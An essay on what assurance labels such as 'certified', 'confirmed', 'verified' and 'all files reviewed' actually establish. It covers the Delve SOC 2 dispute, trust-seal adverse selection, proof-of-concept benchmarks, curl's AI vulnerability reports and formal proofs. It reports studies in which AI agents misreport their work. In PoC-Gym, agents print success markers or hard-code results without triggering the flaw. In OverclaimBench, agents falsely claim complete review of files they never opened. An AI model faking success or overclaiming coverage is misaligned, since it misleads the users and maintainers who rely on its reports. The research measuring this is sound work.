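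The signature may add very little assurance, because an agent that can use the signing key can sign any sentence it generates, including a false one. The false claims of full review that Smyth and colleagues recorded could all have carried valid signatures.

It is safer for a separate build service to hold the signing key instead of the agent. The service runs the scanner, records its version, settings and the hash of the code, and signs the raw output. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, requires a similar separation at its highest build level. With this separation, readers can be fairly confident that the scan took place. They still need to know what "passed" means, since it may mean only that the scanner reported nothing above a chosen severity. If the agent chose which files to submit, the signed record might accurately describe a scan of the wrong files.

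### The allegations against Delve

The dispute over the compliance startup Delve is largely about who wrote and tested what in a SOC 2 report. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT to build the company in 2023, and it soon reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Insight Partners, an investor in Delve, says in *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025) that the company has more than 500 customers and that its AI agents run compliance operations "behind the scenes".

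In December 2025, an email told a few hundred Delve customers that their audit reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet. Kaushik acknowledged that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but assured customers that their own reports remained valid. On March 18, 2026, according to Sherry's Inc. newsletter, an anonymous author published *Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026), an analysis of the leaked files. Deepdelver claims to work for a former customer and accuses the company of writing auditors' conclusions in advance for firms that signed them without real testing.

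The 575 files included 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. One odd sentence about cloud infrastructure appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports (99.8%), though that figure does not measure how similar the reports were overall. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), a vendor's blog post that advertises a rival service, states that only the company name, logo and signature changed between reports. The original post also lists a short company description, a network diagram and an organization chart as parts that customers supplied.

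Some drafts had blanks where the customer's description and signature belonged, yet already included the auditor's tests, results and opinion. Others contained test entries such as "sdf", which Deepdelver treats as a sign that a script filled in the documents. Some of the 494 leaked files may therefore never have become final reports.

All 259 Type II reports state that the auditor could not test the same four controls. For three of them, the stated reasons were that the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. The reports also cite a lack of incidents for the fourth, cyber insurance, although an auditor can check for an insurance policy even if there have been no incidents. If each company independently had even a 5% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 1 in 600,000,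 so the results almost certainly came from a template.

A template alone does not show that the auditors skipped their work, since they could have tested the controls later and corrected the text. Deepdelver argues that they did not, and says that the final reports for two customers, Ziina and Cluely, matched the drafts except for the auditor's digital signature. Anyone with both versions could check this. Deepdelver also says that the standard report recorded daily backups and regular board meetings with "no exceptions noted", but the author's own company had neither. This would be strong evidence against real testing, but it depends on an anonymous account of a company that outsiders cannot identify.

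According to Deepdelver, two firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of Delve's customers in the six months before the investigation and operated from India with little real presence in the United States. An auditor's location is weak evidence of how well it tests. The firms' working papers would be much stronger, because they should record who tested what and when.

One case in the post suggests that a report prepared through Delve could contain real audit work. Deepdelver found that the auditor Prescient's tests and conclusions for Lovable, a Delve customer, were specific to that company, even though the system description used Delve's template. Some of the safeguards described were not among the tested controls. A reader would have had to look at the tests to see that the audit work was real.

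The post also disputes the role of AI. It describes a product made mostly of pre-filled forms, and the alleged report generator appears to be a script that inserted names into a fixed text. If that is right, an AI system did not write the reports' findings. The case is still relevant to AI-written reports, because a language model could vary the wording for each customer and remove the repeated errors that revealed the template.

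### Delve's denial

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the main accusations.

| Deepdelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve writes the auditor's conclusions, and the auditor signs them | Delve issues no reports; licensed auditors independently test controls and issue the final reports |
| The auditors are "certification mills" | They are independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use, and customers may choose their own |
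| Near-identical text shows that the reports are fake | The frameworks are standardized, and the auditors provide the templates |
| The platform supplies invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings | These are starting points that customers must review and edit |
| Only 14 integrations collect data automatically | There are more than 120 automated integrations and subservices |

Both sides accept that Delve supplied draft reports and that templates were used, but they disagree about whether auditors did independent work before signing. The most specific allegation is that the drafts already contained test results and an opinion, and Delve does not say whether they did. Delve describes a process in which customers receive the draft before auditors test the controls, so any results in the draft would have been written before the tests.

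The standardization argument is partly persuasive. Companies that follow the same framework will have similar controls, so similar descriptions of those controls are not suspicious. But test results should record what an auditor found at a particular company, and standardization does not explain why 259 companies would all lack the same triggering events.

### What followed

The Tech (2026) reported that on April 3 the founders called the posts a smear campaign and "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik said the posts combined fabricated claims with data taken out of context. The startup accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Captain Compliance relays a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive reportedly wrote that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. It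 also says Insight Partners removed an article explaining its investment.

Delve said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news observatory, which summarized TechCrunch's reporting. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Removing substandard auditors is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network consisted of established, accredited firms, but it does not prove that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions.

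LiteLLM, a Delve customer, left after the March attack and said it would seek new certification through a competitor, Vanta. Mercor, an AI recruiting startup, was among the companies breached through the poisoned library, and two plaintiffs sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve in a federal court in Texas. ComplianceHub reports that their April 5 complaint cites "at least 494 fabricated compliance reports", which treats every leaked SOC 2 file as a proven fake. The allegations were unproven, and no defendant had been found liable, when ComplianceHub wrote.

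Even if the plaintiffs showed that LiteLLM's reports were worthless, they would presumably still have to connect that failing to the breach. Mercor was not a Delve customer and would have relied on Delve only through LiteLLM. Captain Compliance says the attackers got a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner. A thorough SOC 2 examination might have led LiteLLM to protect those credentials better, but it could not have guaranteed that.

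State boards license American accountants, and the AICPA can discipline its members, so professional bodies could act against any accountant who signed an opinion without doing the work. The blog Captain Compliance raises that possibility without citing any proceeding. It also describes recordings from a Delve employee in which Kaushik questions whether an audit partner reviewed any evidence and seems comfortable with the answer. If authentic, the recordings would be directly relevant to the main dispute, but the blog is a weak source for them because it states many contested claims as fact.

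### Why weak companies seek lightly checked seals

Companies may want a SOC 2 report mainly because their customers demand one. McKenzie argues in *Delve into compliance theatre* that frameworks like SOC 2 are designed to spread from company to company, and that this spread brought in many more firms and created demand for cheap compliance. McKenzie regards selling the appearance of compliance as fraud, distinct from the harmless rule-breaking that startups celebrate.

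According to Deepdelver, Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. Becoming "compliant" took about four hours plus two hours per employee, while doing the work properly later took more than 200 hours. Some large customers accepted the report without reading it, but others asked for proof that the company could not provide. A seller who expects most customers to accept the report unread has little reason to pay for a stricter audit.

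This creates adverse selection, in which the parties most eager for a deal are the ones the other side least wants. A lightly checked seal is worth more to a weak company, which would probably fail a strict audit and has fewer other ways to reassure buyers. A sound company can often rely on its reputation or answer detailed questions.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 companies are sound. Half of the sound companies and 90% of the weak ones apply for a seal, and the certifier approves every applicant. The seal then goes to 400 sound and 180 weak companies, so its precision, the share of seal holders that are sound, is 69%. By comparison, 80% of all companies and 95% of those without the seal are sound. Seeing the seal should therefore lower a reader's confidence under Bayes' rule, because a larger share of weak companies (f = 90%) than of sound ones (s = 50%) have it. If the certifier instead rejected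 nine in ten weak applicants, only 18 weak companies would get the seal and its precision would rise to 96%.

Benjamin Edelman found a similar pattern among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011) compares these sites with others using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests for problems such as harmful downloads and spam after sign-up. By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites tested. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have lowered their odds that the site was trustworthy from 39 to 1 to about 17.5 to 1.

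Most certified sites were still fine, and a visitor who was 95% confident in one would have been about right. A visitor whose confidence rose from 97.5% to 99% because of the seal would have over-trusted the site by 4.4 percentage points. Experiments have tested whether visitors respond to seals in this way.

The gap could have other explanations. Sites that collect personal data or offer downloads have more reason to buy a privacy seal and more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites and found that the difference remained. SiteAdvisor also tested more than the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified, so a site could meet TRUSTe's criteria and still send its visitors spam. In that case the certificate was accurate, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a general sign of safety.

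Sites with a stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. This suggests that TRUSTe's light checking was at fault, rather than seals in general, though the two programs also attracted different sites. In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised.

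No comparable figures exist in the Delve dispute. Deepdelver's evidence concerns how the reports were produced, and it does not compare the security of Delve's customers with that of similar companies. Some companies with good security may have chosen Delve simply because it was quick. If so, the reports would still have been poor evidence of security, but Delve's customers need not have been less secure than average.

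### The case for certifying AI systems

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) supports independent certification of AI with an argument based on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims equally. An AI company that pays for safety staff and testing cannot charge more than a competitor that copies its marketing language, so it has little commercial reason to keep paying for them.

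The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners as evidence. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. The results are consistent with the idea that investors would pay for reliable safety information, but they don't show that a certificate would provide it.

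Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue against relying on disclosure instead of a certifier, because disclosure penalizes honest companies. Competitors, regulators and opposing lawyers can use a frank account of a system's limitations against the company that publishes it, while a company that reveals little avoids that risk. Buyers also have limited reason to trust a disclosure that nobody has verified. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but it applies less to mandatory disclosure, which would expose every company to similar risks.

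They also think companies' internal governance is necessary but not enough, because it is too easy to reverse, as when Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team. They expect regulation to arrive mostly after harm has occurred, and worry that companies will aim only to meet its minimum requirements. Certification would complement the law by rewarding companies that do more.

The paper's proposal differs from an ISO 27001 or 42001 certificate because it concerns the results of using a system. A certifier would look for a baseline of good governance and independently verified evidence of benefits in actual use. The paper gives three reasons for this focus: tests of a model on its own miss the setting in which people use it, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a check before release cannot show how a system performs months later.

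Outcome evidence would address what most buyers care about, but it is hard to obtain. Suppose a hospital's patients do better the year after it adopts an AI system for reading scans. The certifier has to separate the system's effect from the effects of new staff and different patients, ideally with a randomized trial or at least a comparison hospital. By the time the results are in, the developer may have replaced the model, so the certificate would need an expiry rule like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings.

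The lemons problem can also affect certifiers. If AI companies choose and pay their certifier, and buyers cannot tell strict certificates from lax ones, a strict certifier may lose business to a cheaper rival. Akerlof's reasoning suggests that buyers would eventually discount all certificates. Until then, a lax certifier profits only if enough buyers accept its seal, so it has a reason to look stricter than it is. Accreditation could limit this, provided that the accreditation body re-examines a sample of certified systems itself and publishes how often each certifier's approved systems later fail, so that buyers can compare certifiers.

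## Confirmed and verified: what a demonstrated exploit or a proof shows

A claim about a single security flaw is easier to check than a claim about a whole company, because someone can often run the program and watch it fail. Reports on such flaws tend to use "confirmed" and "verified" rather than "certified". No common standard governs how AI systems use "confirmed", so the word can mean anything from a model's opinion to an attack on a real victim.

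### What "confirmed" can mean

Suppose an AI system reports that a website's upload page lets visitors overwrite files outside the upload folder. The table lists what "confirmed" might mean in a report of this flaw.

| Meaning | Evidence needed | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the flaw plausible | An argument that cites the code | The model may have misread the code |
| A test reaches the suspect code | A record of which lines ran | The code may have handled the input correctly |
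| A test triggers the fault | An effect that only the flaw explains, such as a new file in a forbidden folder | The test may have created the effect itself |
| Someone else reproduces it | A separate run on a fresh copy of the software | Both runs may have used an unrealistic setup |
| An attacker could exploit it in practice | A successful attack on a normal configuration, with only the access an outsider would have | The project may never have promised to prevent this |
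| The maintainer accepts it | A fix or a public security advisory | Attackers may never bother with it |
| Attackers use it | Logs or malicious code from real incidents | The attacks may be rare |

The order is only approximate, because maintainers accept many flaws that nobody has exploited, and attackers sometimes use a flaw before its maintainer knows about it. Evidence for the last row comes from incidents, so a code scan can't supply it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers have exploited, and a published demonstration is not enough to get a flaw listed.

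Some confirmations come from the model that made the claim. Anthropic ends its search process for Mythos Preview by giving the bug report to a new copy of the model and asking it to confirm that the report is "real and interesting", according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). This step removes many trivial findings, but the new copy may share the first one's blind spots.

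A triggered fault is strong evidence of a real bug if a reliable tool detects it. AddressSanitizer, for example, adds checks to a program and stops it when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues used such tools when an earlier model, Opus 4.6, searched the Firefox browser, and all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox were real. But a real bug may be of little use to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The error can crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

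### Success messages without the flaw

A proof of concept is a program or input meant to show that someone can trigger a flaw. In *POC-GYM*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write proofs of concept for 20 known flaws in Java software. Each agent had the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. Its program had to finish without crashing and print an agreed success marker. The instructions were to print the marker only after checking that the attack had worked.

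Of 338 runs, 116 produced a program that passed the run-time checks. The experimenters then compared the lines each program had executed with the location of the flaw, which the benchmark's creators had worked out from the developers' patch. Only 65 of the 116 programs had reached it. If every program that passed the run-time checks were labelled "confirmed", at most 56% of those labels would be correct, because a program can reach the flawed code without triggering the flaw.

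In most runs the agent also received a suggested path through the code, from where an attacker's input enters to a sensitive operation. Its program had to reach the end of that path, which made passing much harder.

| Setting | Runs | Passed run-time checks | Reached the vulnerable code | Share of passes that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggested path | 60 | 52 | 22 | 42% |
| Suggested path, with its end required | 278 | 64 | 43 | 67% |

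The stricter check approved far fewer runs, and a larger share of its approvals held up. Gezgin and colleagues caution that the path also changed the agent's instructions, so the check may not explain the whole difference. They used models from 2025, and newer ones may write better programs.

A success marker can appear without the flaw being triggered because the agent writes the program that prints it. The experimenters found several examples when they inspected programs that had passed but missed the flaw. For a flaw in a library that unpacks archives, one agent wrote its own careless unpacking routine and attacked that, without ever calling the library's. Other programs had the expected result written into them. One printed a second success message whatever the outcome, even after an error. In another case, a new file was supposed to prove that an attack had worked, but the program had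 used the library to create the file in the ordinary way.

Other mistakes came from the agent's instructions. Another language model had prepared the goal for each attack and selected the suggested paths. If the goal was too general, or the path ran through unrelated code, the agent could follow its instructions exactly and still miss the flaw.

An agent can produce a false pass without intending to deceive. The procedure repeats attempts until a program passes, so each retry adds another chance for a mistake to be accepted. If each attempt had a 10% chance of passing falsely and no chance of passing genuinely, ten independent attempts would produce a false pass about 65% of the time. Readers can't see this risk if the report mentions only the attempt that passed.

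The 65 programs that reached the vulnerable code have better support, but they may not all be real exploits. PoC-Gym's location check counts any executed line within the vulnerable section, whatever the input. If the upload page mishandles only certain unusual file names, a test with an ordinary name could run every faulty line and do no harm. The experimenters inspected by hand only the programs that missed the location, not these 65.

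Running each program on the patched software as well would help, because a genuine exploit should work on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one. If a program reports success on both, something other than the flaw is producing that result. The benchmark includes patched versions, but neither of the study's checks uses them.

### Checking what the attack changed

A more demanding method checks for the attack's effect. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that often control money. The tool starts from a written finding and collects the functions involved, along with any needed to set up the attack. For instance, a test may have to make a deposit before it can show that an attacker can withdraw too much.

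A language model then writes the test. Fixed rules remove any code that redefines the contract's own functions, which blocks the most obvious way for the test to attack an imitation of the contract instead of the real one. If the test fails to run, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

Finally, the tool measures something relevant before and after the attack, such as which account controls the contract. If control passes from the owner to the attacker, the tool has evidence of a flaw. It confirms the finding only if the measurement changes in a way that fits the report. The method still relies partly on a language model, which chooses what to measure and judges whether the change fits.

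Two experts reviewed the confirmations on two benchmarks of known flaws and upheld 117 of 119 on one and 365 of 370 on the other, or about 98% and 99%. When tests only had to run to completion, without the before-and-after comparison, 88% and 93% of them were valid.

The comparison mattered much more on contracts that no longer had the flaw. Chen and colleagues patched 239 contracts but left the descriptions of the flaws unchanged, to see whether a persuasive report could mislead the tool. Tests ran to completion on 121 of the contracts. A system that treated a completed test as confirmation would have confirmed about half of these nonexistent flaws. The before-and-after comparison rejected all but two of the 121.

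SmartPoC's 98% and PoC-Gym's 56% cannot be compared directly, because the studies used different software and models, and one relied on expert verdicts while the other checked a location. Comparing their methods is still informative, because PoC-Gym's run-time checks depend heavily on what the agent's program prints, whereas SmartPoC's depend on what the attack changes in the contract.

The 98% figure also comes from benchmarks that contain almost only real flaws. When Chen and colleagues ran SmartPoC on the raw output of six scanners, experts upheld 75% to 80% of a random sample of its confirmations. The lowest figure, 64 of 85, came from 114 recently published contracts, which are probably the closest to everyday use.

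That sample allows a rough estimate of how often SmartPoC confirms false claims. The scanners made 545 claims about the recent contracts, and SmartPoC confirmed 236. If the sampled verdicts hold for the rest, about a third of the claims were true and the tool confirmed about 16% of the false ones. On the patched contracts, it confirmed less than 1%. One likely reason for the difference is that a patch removes the reported behavior, while a scanner's false alarm may describe behavior that is real but intended. For example, a report may correctly describe an owner changing a fee, which the contract is meant to allow. Short reports also led to wrong confirmations. For the scanner with the shortest findings, the experts traced 14 of 20 wrong confirmations to the model misreading the description.

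Another approach uses a separate checker, rather than the attacking agent, to decide whether an attack succeeded. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent on one machine and the target website on another. The checker hides random secrets in the target, for example in a file that visitors should not be able to read. An agent that submits the right secret has almost certainly broken in, because it has no practical way to guess the text. When the full system relied on its agents' own claims of success instead, only 42% of those claims were right. For a simpler single agent, the figure was 19%.

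Oke and colleagues give the checker's precision as 100% "by construction", because they define success as passing it. The checker can still pass an attack that used a different flaw from the one reported, since obtaining a secret shows that the agent got in but not how. In some of the experiments, they therefore also required the attack to match the reported flaw's location and method. The checker covers only attacks with a visible effect on the server, which excludes those that overload a website or run in another visitor's browser.

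### When an attempt to confirm a flaw fails

Effect-based checks miss many real flaws. ULYSSES produced working exploits for 10 of 25 known flaws when given the basic facts from a public advisory, but for only 4 without them. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The system had the type and suspected location of each flaw and could read the source code, yet it exploited only 12.

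Sajadi and colleagues conclude that a failed exploit attempt does not disprove a report, which should stay open for manual review. Suppose a reader thinks a report has a 50% chance of being right, and a system like AXE exploits 30% of real flaws and never confirms a false report. By Bayes' rule, a failed attempt should lower the reader's estimate only to 41%. A reader who takes "not confirmed" to mean "false" would dismiss many real flaws.

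Successful attempts are much more useful, particularly if someone else can repeat them. Of AXE's 12 proofs of concept, 11 included a way to recognize success and instructions that reproduced it. A maintainer with such a report can run the demonstration instead of trusting the word "confirmed".

### The curl reports

Twice in 2026, curl's maintainers were able to compare an AI system's labels with their own judgment. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the project's code and sent them the results, which included five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gives the maintainers' verdict in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a page of blog posts on daniel.haxx.se.

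After several hours of work, the security team accepted one of the five findings as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives that pointed to shortcomings already described in curl's documentation. Stenberg found the word "confirmed" "a little amusing" because the AI had applied it by itself.

The false positives show why a maintainer's judgment differs from a technical test. If a library's documentation tells programmers to check their input before calling a function, a test that skips this check may trigger a fault every time. Anyone could reproduce the fault, but the maintainers might reasonably say the mistake is the caller's.

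Of the five claims that the May report called "confirmed", one was correct, a precision of 20%. Five claims are too few for a reliable estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 72%. The report also described about twenty bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, and Stenberg says that barely any of these more modest claims were false positives.

In early November, curl received a much larger batch of reports from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks enrolled open-source projects. The email announced 45 "security vulnerabilities", and the attached reports included tests to reproduce them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts.

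| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The 11% precision of "vulnerability" has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 24%. The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it described, so a maintainer who trusted the label and followed the advice would have made curl less safe.

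Still, nearly all the reports identified real problems. Stenberg considers them high in quality but thinks they label too many bugs as vulnerabilities. The scanner did not exaggerate their severity much, rating 44 low and one medium.

The maintainers have also been raising their requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, and they now class more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. If a quarter of the 36 ordinary bugs would have qualified under the old standard, precision would have been 31% instead of 11%.

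Both batches come from a single heavily tested project, curl. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before the May scan, so the easier flaws were probably gone and the base rate of real flaws was lower. A project that has never used such tools might accept a much larger share of the reports.

In January 2026, bad reports led curl to end its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. According to Oke and colleagues, about 20% of submissions were faulty AI-generated reports that were fluent and plausible but lacked any working demonstration. GitHub revised its own program in May and now asks for proofs of concept that show a real security impact.

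Closing the bounty did not reduce curl's workload for long. According to daniel.haxx.se, reports improved sharply from around March, and by late May they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. Ending payments may have discouraged careless submissions, but AI models also improved over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much the closure helped. A detailed, well-written report takes longer to reject than an obviously bad one, so a wrong "confirmed" may now take up more of maintainers' time than it used to.

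### How often reviewers agree with Anthropic's models

Anthropic's early figures on agreement were more favorable than its later ones. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the source of the May figures on findings the model had rated high or critical, covers a much larger group. Reviewers rated only 1,094 of the 1,587 valid findings high or critical, so they agreed with the model's exact severity rating on at most 69%, and on fewer if they also moved some findings between high and critical.

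Differences between the two groups may explain the gap. Anthropic sent its most severe findings to reviewers first, and the flaws in the April sample may have been unusually clear. The April figure could also include findings that the model rated medium or low.

Selection can also make a model look better than it is. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that without knowing the false alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the published examples are representative. The article also warns that language models do best on software like the code they trained on, such as popular open-source projects. Precision measured on those projects may overstate precision on medical devices or industrial control systems.

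Maintainers' responses are further evidence of whether findings are real. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had "acknowledged" 3,635 of them. Anthropic's glossary defines an acknowledgment as any response from the maintainer, so an acknowledged finding may have been rejected. A patch is better evidence that the maintainer accepted the finding. Maintainers had patched 629, or 12% of those reported, but patches take time, so this figure is a poor estimate of how many findings were real.

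Garrity questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate because its public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). The comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the issue was already known or when a change to its details creates a new entry. A withdrawn finding may well describe a real bug.

Outsiders can't settle most of these questions yet, because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were unpatched. Anthropic publishes hashes of many findings and reveals the details later, when readers can check that the findings haven't changed in the meantime.

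### What a formal proof leaves open

A test can show only what happened in particular runs. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to show that a program has a stated property for every possible input. This is the strongest sense of "verified". If the proof's assumptions hold, the label's precision for that property should be close to 100%. Readers can still over-trust the label if they care about a different property.

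Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always produces a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also has this property. To rule this out, the proof would also have to show that the output contains the same items as the input. Even then, it would not cover how long the program takes or whether it leaks private data.

CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, has a much more ambitious proof. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run, and CompCert's developers proved that its main stages preserve the program's meaning. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs.

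One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The test should always be true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false, because the compiler had treated −1 as a very large positive number. The mistake was in an early stage of translation that the proof did not yet cover. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover that kind of conversion.

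A different bug involved the proof's assumptions about the hardware. CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for the space a PowerPC processor allows. The formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler could violate it without contradicting the proof. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no errors in the middle stages of CompCert, which the proof covered. They found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. The proof still gave readers who knew which stages it covered good reason to trust them more than those of any other compiler in the study, but "verified compiler" did not mean that no program would ever come out wrong.

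A similar misunderstanding can arise with software written in "memory-safe" languages. These languages prevent most memory errors automatically, but many let programmers bypass the protection where they need direct control of the hardware. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in code that bypassed the protection, within a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared servers. The flaw lets a malicious virtual machine write to memory outside its own, although the model could not build a working exploit. A customer who heard that the program was memory-safe could easily have assumed the guarantee covered all of it.

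Language models can now help choose which properties to prove. Chen and colleagues describe recent systems that generate candidate properties for smart contracts, which reduces the work for experts. But a model that has to deliver a program with a proof might choose a property that is easy to satisfy. Proof-checking software would accept the result because it tests whether the proof is valid, not whether the property is useful. Someone has to read the property, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

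Even a perfect proof can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a payments service is safe only if it meets three requirements, and a reader is 80% sure of each. If the requirements are independent, the chance that the service meets all three is 51%. A proof of one requirement raises that chance to 64%. A reader who sees the word "verified" and becomes certain that the whole service is safe over-trusts it by 36 percentage points.

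## Complete review: what the report says was done and what was done

A maintainer can check a reported flaw by running the demonstration, but a report that lists no flaws gives them nothing to run. The code may be sound, or the reviewer may never have opened the file that contains the flaw. To judge which is more likely, readers depend on the report's statement of scope, such as "all files reviewed". That statement is also an assurance, and if it is false, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the code is sound.

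### What a clean report is worth

Let p be the chance that a system has a serious flaw before the review, and d the chance that the review catches a flaw that exists. If the review never raises a false alarm, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report is:

p·(1−d) / (p·(1−d) + 1 − p)

If 300 of 1,000 systems have a flaw, a review that catches 90% of flaws misses 30 of them, so 30 of its 730 clean reports are wrong, or 4%. A review that catches half misses 150, so 150 of its 850 clean reports are wrong, or 18%. Clean reports from the two reviews could have identical wording. A reader who expects the better review and gets the worse one over-trusts the report by about 14 percentage points.

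Coverage, the share of the material that the reviewer actually read or tested, limits d. If a reviewer catches 90% of the flaws in the files it reads but reads only 56% of the files, it catches about half of all flaws, assuming they are spread evenly across files. The remaining risk is then 18%, compared with 4% if the same reviewer had read every file.

### Comparing agents' claims with their tool records

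Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test suite that compares what agents say they reviewed with a record of the files they opened. In each of its five tasks, an agent must write a one-page brief on a collection of files in which the experimenters planted defects.

| Task | Material | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 code files | 4, including full card numbers returned to callers |
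| Infrastructure review | 100 configuration files | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 code files | 4, including a batch operation that checks permission for only the first account |
| Proof review | 240 files of mathematical proofs | 3 incorrect steps |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 backlog documents | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

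Each collection was small enough for every commercial model to process at once. The prompts were neutral and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

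To measure coverage, the experimenters identified lines that appear in only one file of a collection. A file counted as "touched" if at least one such line appeared in the output of a tool the agent had used, so listing a file's name was not enough. Files opened by subagents (helper agents that the main agent can start) also counted. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's final report with the list of touched and untouched files and put the run in one of three categories.

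In an overclaim, the agent falsely states that it read everything. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In an omission, the agent does not claim to have read everything, but it does not mention what it left unread. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. However, compiling a file does not show its text to the model, and the agent never opened 85 of the modules. In an admission, the agent discloses what it did not read. Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a large group of unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

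In 774 runs (67.9%), the model left a file unread. Of these runs, 52.8% were overclaims, 27.5% omissions and 19.6% admissions. Smyth and colleagues call the first two categories misleading, 80.4% in total. The balance between overclaims and omissions varied a good deal from model to model.

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete runs: overclaim | Incomplete runs: omission | Incomplete runs: admission |
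|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6's share was 76%, mostly because its reports didn't mention that the work was incomplete. A test that counted only false statements would have ranked it best by a wide margin.

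### Missed defects

Runs with a false claim of complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%. If we treat these as miss rates for a single flaw and use the 30% prior from above, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would be 20% for a run with a false claim and 12% for a run that touched every file.

The ratio pools tasks of different difficulty, so it does not isolate the effect of overclaiming. The runs that admitted a gap did worst, missing 76.8% of defects, but many of those were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to find. Whether the agent had seen the evidence mattered most. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. An agent that admits a gap may miss as much as one that hides it, but its user knows to look further.

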